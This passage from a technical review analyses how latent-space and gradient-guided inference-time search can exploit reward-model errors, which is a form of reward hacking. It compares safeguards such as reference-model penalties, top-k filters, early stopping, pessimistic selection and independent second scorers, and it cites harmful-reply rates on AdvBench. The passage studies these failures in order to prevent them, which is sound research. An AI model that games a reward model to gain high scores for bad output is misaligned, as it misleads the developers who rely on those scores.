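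The closest published test seems to be an experiment by Mishra and colleagues, who were checking whether a prompt full of worked examples could imitate steering. As a baseline, they gave a model a question and a steered answer, then measured the distance between its hidden states with and without steering. Adding the worked examples moved the states even further from the steered ones. Mishra and colleagues did not relate these distances to text quality or reward-model scores, so the experiment shows that hidden states can be compared this way, but not that the comparison detects scoring errors.

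However, they also found that replacing each steered state with the natural state of the closest token recovered the original prompt exactly in most cases, even under strong steering, so an edited state can be far from every natural state and still correspond clearly to the right word. A large $d_t$ may therefore only show that the search made a large edit. When a method adds one vector at a single layer and the comparison uses that layer, $d_t$ is the length of that vector.

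Small distances can also mislead, because a short step can change the text a lot if the output is sensitive to that direction. For final hidden states, it may be better to compute the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities that the two states produce. This would ignore movement that doesn't affect the output and give more weight to movement that does. Even then, an unusual hidden state is at best a hint that the reward model's score is wrong.

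### Scorers that read hidden states

If hidden states contain information about correctness, a scorer could read them directly. In *Latent Thinking Optimization*, Du, Dong and Ning (2025) trained a classifier to do this for Huginn-3.5B, a language model that computes 32 steps of hidden states before it writes an answer. The classifier's area under the ROC curve for telling correct from incorrect answers was close to 100% on a set of school mathematics problems and about 80% on Python programming problems.

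The method then uses the classifier's score $r$ to select among several candidates from the policy. It accepts each with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest score among them. As $\beta$ approaches zero, this becomes best-of-N, which always picks the highest-scoring candidate. Du and colleagues warn that selecting this way could exploit the classifier's errors.

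On the mathematics problems where the classifier looked almost perfect, selection raised Huginn's accuracy only from 51.7% to 53.8%. Either Huginn's candidates for a given problem were nearly all right or nearly all wrong, or the classifier mostly separated easy problems from hard ones. Either way, its success across problems is weak evidence that it can choose between answers to the same prompt, as a search must. Selection helped ordinary language models much more. With Llama-2-13B, it raised GSM8K accuracy from 30.6% to 53.4%, while majority voting reached 41.7%.

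*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, which adds the policy's last-layer hidden states as a second input to a text-based reward model. R2M was designed for reinforcement learning, where the policy changes while a standard reward model stays fixed. After each round, R2M updates the part that combines the two inputs, training it to prefer the answer R2M scored highest for each prompt over the one it scored lowest. An answer that R2M overrates can therefore be used as an example of a good answer in training.

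Despite that risk, accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback preference comparisons rose from 72.3% for the original reward model to 77.4% and 78.6% with two different policies. Before the updates, adding hidden states had lowered accuracy to 68.3% and 69.2%. In reinforcement learning with an 8-billion-parameter policy, the full method reached a win rate of 38.2%, versus 30.2% for the standard reward model. Replacing the hidden states with random noise gave 26.4%, and omitting the updates gave 27.4%. Huang and colleagues conclude that the states are useful only once the reward model has learned to interpret them.

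Neither method lets a search edit the states that the scorer reads, but latent-space search would edit them. Suppose an edit on the house prompt narrows the gap between the logits of "quiet" and "old" from 1 to 0.8 and also raises the scorer's output by 5 points. The most probable token is still "quiet", so the text hasn't changed and the higher score is a mistake. A text-only reward model would give the text the same score before and after the edit.

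Re-reading is one way to prevent this. The search would decode each candidate, pass the text through the unmodified policy, and give the scorer only the hidden states from that second pass. Identical texts would then get identical scores, and the search could exploit the scorer only by finding text that the scorer overrates. This should work for R2M and for ordinary language models. It doesn't suit Huginn, because Huginn's hidden steps start from random noise, so re-reading an answer can't recover the states that led to it.

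## Which limits on the search keep scores meaningful?

Developers can also restrict the search so that it proposes fewer candidates the reward model cannot judge. Most experiments with such limits measure the quality of the final answers rather than the accuracy of the scores, so they show whether a limit helps but seldom show why.

### A price on improbable text

SEA and ∇-Reasoner both add the reference model's log probability to the reward. Wang and colleagues argue that maximising the reward alone could push the text away from the distribution on which the reward model is well calibrated. They assume this distribution is the policy's own, which is only roughly true when the reward model was trained on other models' answers.

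Yuan and colleagues tested SEA without this term, using a one-billion-parameter base model as the policy. On AdvBench, the number of harmful replies rose from 29 to 66 out of 520. They also ran SEA on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Version of SEA | AdvBench reward | Harmful replies | TruthfulQA reward | Truthful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
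| Four starting answers | −5.61 | 5.58% | −3.64 | 78% |
| Four, no reference term | −6.46 | 12.69% | −3.87 | 71% |
| One starting answer | −6.84 | 13.65% | −4.11 | 69% |
| One, no reference term | −7.83 | 25.38% | −4.26 | 76% |

The term clearly helps on AdvBench. Removing it lowered both the reward and the quality of the text, which suggests that the term helps the search find good text. If it worked mainly by preventing overrated text, removing it should have raised the reward while lowering quality. The term may help the search because the reward model's gradient is more informative when the text is readable.

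Two AdvBench rows allow a rough comparison of SEA with and without the reference term at similar scores. With four starts and no term, SEA had a reward of −6.46 and 12.69% harmful replies. With one start and the term, it had a reward of −6.84 and 13.65% harmful replies. The replies were about equally safe, so the comparison gives no sign that the term makes a given score more trustworthy. This is weak evidence because the number of starts also differs.

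A large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty. A fixed limit on surprisal would avoid this problem but would also exclude good answers to which the policy assigns low probability, and finding such answers is a main reason to use latent-space search.

### Keeping to the policy's likelier tokens

A stricter approach limits which tokens the search can choose. Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *COLD Decoding*, searched over logits to satisfy constraints, such as writing a sentence that fits between a given beginning and ending. Their objective rewarded fluency, but the other constraints competed with it, so taking the highest searched logit at each position could still produce poor English. They therefore chose each token by

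$$y_t = \arg\max_{v \in V_k(x,\,y_{<t})} \ell_t(v),$$

where $\ell_t$ holds the searched logits and $V_k$ contains the $k$ tokens that the language model rates most probable after the text so far. On the house prompt, $k$ = 2 rules out "purple", however high its searched logit. The filter can also repair mismatches between neighbouring tokens, because it recomputes the list after each choice. After "New", a short list would probably include "York" but not "Angeles".

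Human raters scored the results on a five-point scale. As $k$ rose from 2 to 100, the grammar score fell from 4.38 to 3.80. The score for fit with the given ending rose from 2.88 at $k$ = 2 to 3.09 at $k$ = 10, then stopped improving. Limiting the search to a small $k$ therefore reduced its control over the content, but raising $k$ made the text less fluent.

SEA uses a similar filter, both during optimisation and when it turns the logits into text. Yuan and colleagues set $k$ to 10 for AdvBench and TruthfulQA but to 1,000 for the two mathematics sets. The filter was therefore at its loosest on GSM8K, where SEA's reward was 5.5 points higher than best-of-64's but its accuracy was almost the same. Other settings differed too, so the looser filter may not have caused the gap in reward.

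Even with $k$ = 10, the filter allows $10^{40}$ possible 40-token answers. It also limits a token's rank rather than its probability. Any $k$ above 1 would let through the second most probable token after "Los", even if its probability were one in ten thousand. The filter also doesn't stop reward models from overrating fluent answers. REFORM found such answers using only a policy's most probable tokens, although that policy had learned to write bad answers.

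### Rewriting the answer afterwards

SEA optimises a fixed number of positions, set before the right length for the answer is known, so the text may break off early or repeat itself. Yuan and colleagues therefore have the policy revise the result, using one prompt that shows only the answer and another that also shows the question. Both include an instruction to preserve the original meaning, but the policy may still change the content, and if the prompt includes the question, it can solve the problem again.

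Revision probably brings the text closer to what the reward model can judge, but the score from the search applies to the old text, so the revised answer needs a new score. A search with several parallel runs should revise and rescore every candidate before choosing one. Suppose one candidate scores 7 before revision and 3 afterwards, while another scores 5 and then 4. Choosing before revision returns the first, although the second scores higher after revision. The first candidate's score may have dropped so far because it depended on odd wording, or because the revision damaged the content. In mathematics, comparing the final results before and after revision helps to tell which happened.

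Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, argue that SEA often produces incoherent text and that the policy's ability limits how well it can repair that text. In their tests, which included the revision step, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated SEA's answers 7.34 for helpfulness on average, compared with 8.03 for the unedited policy, Llama-3.1-8B. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, SEA raised this policy's accuracy from 44.1% to 49.9% but lowered that of a 3-billion-parameter policy from 39.5% to 30.7%.

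The helpfulness result conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' own tests, in which three judges strongly preferred SEA. Lin and Zhang compared SEA with their own method and used different policies, which may explain part of the conflict. Still, their results are a good reason not to assume that revision makes searched text safe to use.

### Changing less of the answer

LatentSeek edits only the opening fraction $\rho$ of an answer. Li and colleagues tested six policies at different values of $\rho$, and five did best at 0.1 or 0.2. The exception, Qwen2.5-14B, peaked near 0.6 but stayed above 91% throughout. Qwen2.5-1.5B improved sharply up to 0.2, then fell steeply.

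The small model's fall may partly reflect the size of its edits. For GSM8K with the JSON prompt, Li and colleagues list a step size of 10 for the small model, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 for the others. With Adam, the first update moves each number by about the step size, so the same $\rho$ can mean a far larger edit. A developer who limits $\rho$ should therefore also limit the step size.

The position of the edit also matters. Li and colleagues found that editing the opening of the answer raised accuracy on GSM8K by an average of 12.7 points over plain answers, while editing a stretch starting 40% of the way through raised it by 5.2, less than half as much.

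Lin and Zhang choose positions by the policy's uncertainty instead. Their method, GGRO, is a close relative of latent-space search that uses the reward gradient to pick tokens rather than to edit vectors. It works in four steps:

1. The policy writes its most probable tokens until the entropy of its next-token distribution exceeds a threshold. This completes one segment.
2. The reward model's gradient on the segment suggests a new first token, chosen from 25 candidates.
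3. The policy rewrites the segment from that token, and the search repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has up to eight versions.
4. The reward model picks the best version, and the policy moves on to the next segment.

The printed formula for step 2 favours tokens that would lower the reward. GGRO's segments scored higher than ordinary ones, so the code presumably uses the opposite sign.

An entropy of 1.5 nats is equivalent to an even choice among about 4.5 tokens. The house prompt has an entropy of only 0.59 nats, so GGRO would not intervene there with a threshold of 1.5 nats. Lin and Zhang tested several thresholds on 100 harmful requests, each with an answer that already began "Sure, I can help with that."

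| Entropy threshold | Inserted tokens | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.2% | 25% |
| 1.0 | 13.8% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 9.7% | 26% |
| 2.0 | 6.3% | 38% |
| 2.5 | 3.1% | 38% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.5 removed about 40% of the insertions but led to one more harmful reply. Safety got noticeably worse above 1.5.

Lin and Zhang also measured reward and accuracy on MMLU-Pro as computation increased. With best-of-N, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising. With GGRO, accuracy rose steadily and the reward levelled off. This is encouraging for a method that uses reward gradients, but they tested GGRO with at most eight versions of a segment, so a longer run might have overoptimised as well. The gradient may also matter less than the selection on this test. The method reached 52.9% without the gradient, compared with 54.0% for the full version and 44.1% for the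 unedited policy.

GGRO loses reliability mainly because the reward model has to score unfinished answers, while most reward models are trained on complete ones. Lin and Zhang rely on earlier work in which scores for segments ending at high-entropy points correlated well with scores for the finished answers. That work used ordinary text, so the correlation may be weaker after an inserted token.

### Stopping at a good score

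LatentSeek stops searching once the score passes a threshold, which took fewer than two updates on average on GSM8K and MATH-500. Stopping at a good score helps because it gives the search less chance to find an extreme one. In the earlier example, one in 1,000 ordinary samples is nonsense that the reward model scores above everything else. Accepting the first answer that scores in the top tenth returns nonsense 1% of the time, however many draws it takes, while picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers returns it 63% of the time.

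Stopping early is less effective if the search itself produces the nonsense. If a tenth of the candidates are nonsense, stopping at the same threshold returns nonsense 53% of the time, which is better than the 99.9% for best-of-64 but still not safe. Stopping early also misses any better answer that would have come later. Because the zero point of a reward is arbitrary for each prompt, the threshold should be based on the scores of ordinary answers to the same prompt.

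∇-Reasoner instead limits the number of attempts. In its main experiments, it generates at most eight continuations per problem, then finishes the answer by ordinary generation. The cap limits how often a score that is high by chance can decide a token, but the gradient still influences which tokens the search proposes.

### Choosing cautiously

Huang and colleagues, who proved the coverage bounds for best-of-N, also designed a selection rule that doesn't get worse as N grows. Their rule is pessimistic, meaning that it allows for the possibility that a high score is wrong. The error bound grows with the coverage measure $C$, so the rule penalises $C$. Up to constants, it chooses the policy $\nu$ that maximises

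$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}[r] - \frac{\beta}{2}\,C(\nu),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\nu(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x)\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

with $\lambda$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. The method approximates this distribution by drawing ordinary samples and rejecting some of them. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no answer becomes more than $1 + 1/\beta$ times as likely as before, regardless of how many samples the method draws.

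Suppose 9.9% of ordinary answers are good and score 0.8, 90% are mediocre and score 0.5, and 0.1% are nonsense and score 1. With $\beta$ = 0.05, $\lambda$ is 0.48, and the rule returns a good answer 63% of the time and nonsense only 1% of the time. But it often returns a mediocre answer even when a better one is available, in this example 36% of the time. In Huang and colleagues' experiments on GSM8K, accuracy fell at large N with best-of-N but not with this rule.

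The guarantee assumes that the candidates are ordinary samples and that the reward model's error on them is small. Latent-space search breaks both assumptions. If a tenth of the candidates in the example are nonsense and the others keep their proportions, the same rule returns nonsense 72% of the time. The rule still limits how much selection can raise each answer's probability, but the search has already made nonsense common among the candidates.

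The theory could still apply if the search replaced the policy. A developer would run the search from independent random starts with fixed settings, grade a sample of the results, and use the grades to measure the reward model's error. The guarantee would then hold relative to the search's output. This wouldn't work for a search that always returns the same text, because there would be only one text to choose from.

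*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* takes a different approach and tunes the strength of selection. Its procedure, HedgeTune, looks for the setting at which true quality peaks. The paper also introduces Best-of-Poisson, which randomises the number of samples and, when rewards are uniformly distributed, comes very close to the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence. For best-of-N, let $q(u)$ be the average quality of answers that score higher than a share $u$ of all candidates. The expected quality of the selected answer is then

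$$\int_0^1 q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du,$$

and tuning means choosing the N that makes this largest. Estimating $q(u)$ requires some graded answers.

A setting tuned on ordinary samples can fail badly on samples from a search. In the example used for early stopping, the best N for ordinary samples is 31. If a search makes a tenth of the candidates nonsense, selecting from 31 gives an average quality of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Selecting from three gives 0.55, barely better than the 0.50 of a single ordinary sample. The tuning data should therefore come from the search, and changing the step size or the reward model would require new data.

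### Checking the winner with another scorer

Developers can also check the winner with a scorer that the search never used, such as an exact answer check, a language model judge or a reward model built on a different base. The scorer compares the winner with an ordinary answer to the same prompt, and the developer returns the ordinary answer if the winner does worse. The earlier limits can reduce how often the winner does worse, but they still rely on the guiding reward model to choose it.

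Suppose 20% of winners are overrated nonsense, and the second scorer rejects 90% of those and 10% of the good ones. Users then receive nonsense 2% of the time instead of 20%, and they receive the ordinary answer the 26% of the time that the second scorer rejects the winner. If the second scorer shares half of the first one's errors, it rejects only half of the nonsense, and users still receive nonsense 10% of the time. The second scorer should therefore differ from the first as much as possible.

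The second scorer should also judge only the search's final answer. If the search keeps submitting new answers until one passes, the risk of a false approval grows with every attempt, as it does with GradCuit's verifier. The scorer then becomes part of the search, and a developer would need another scorer to check the result.
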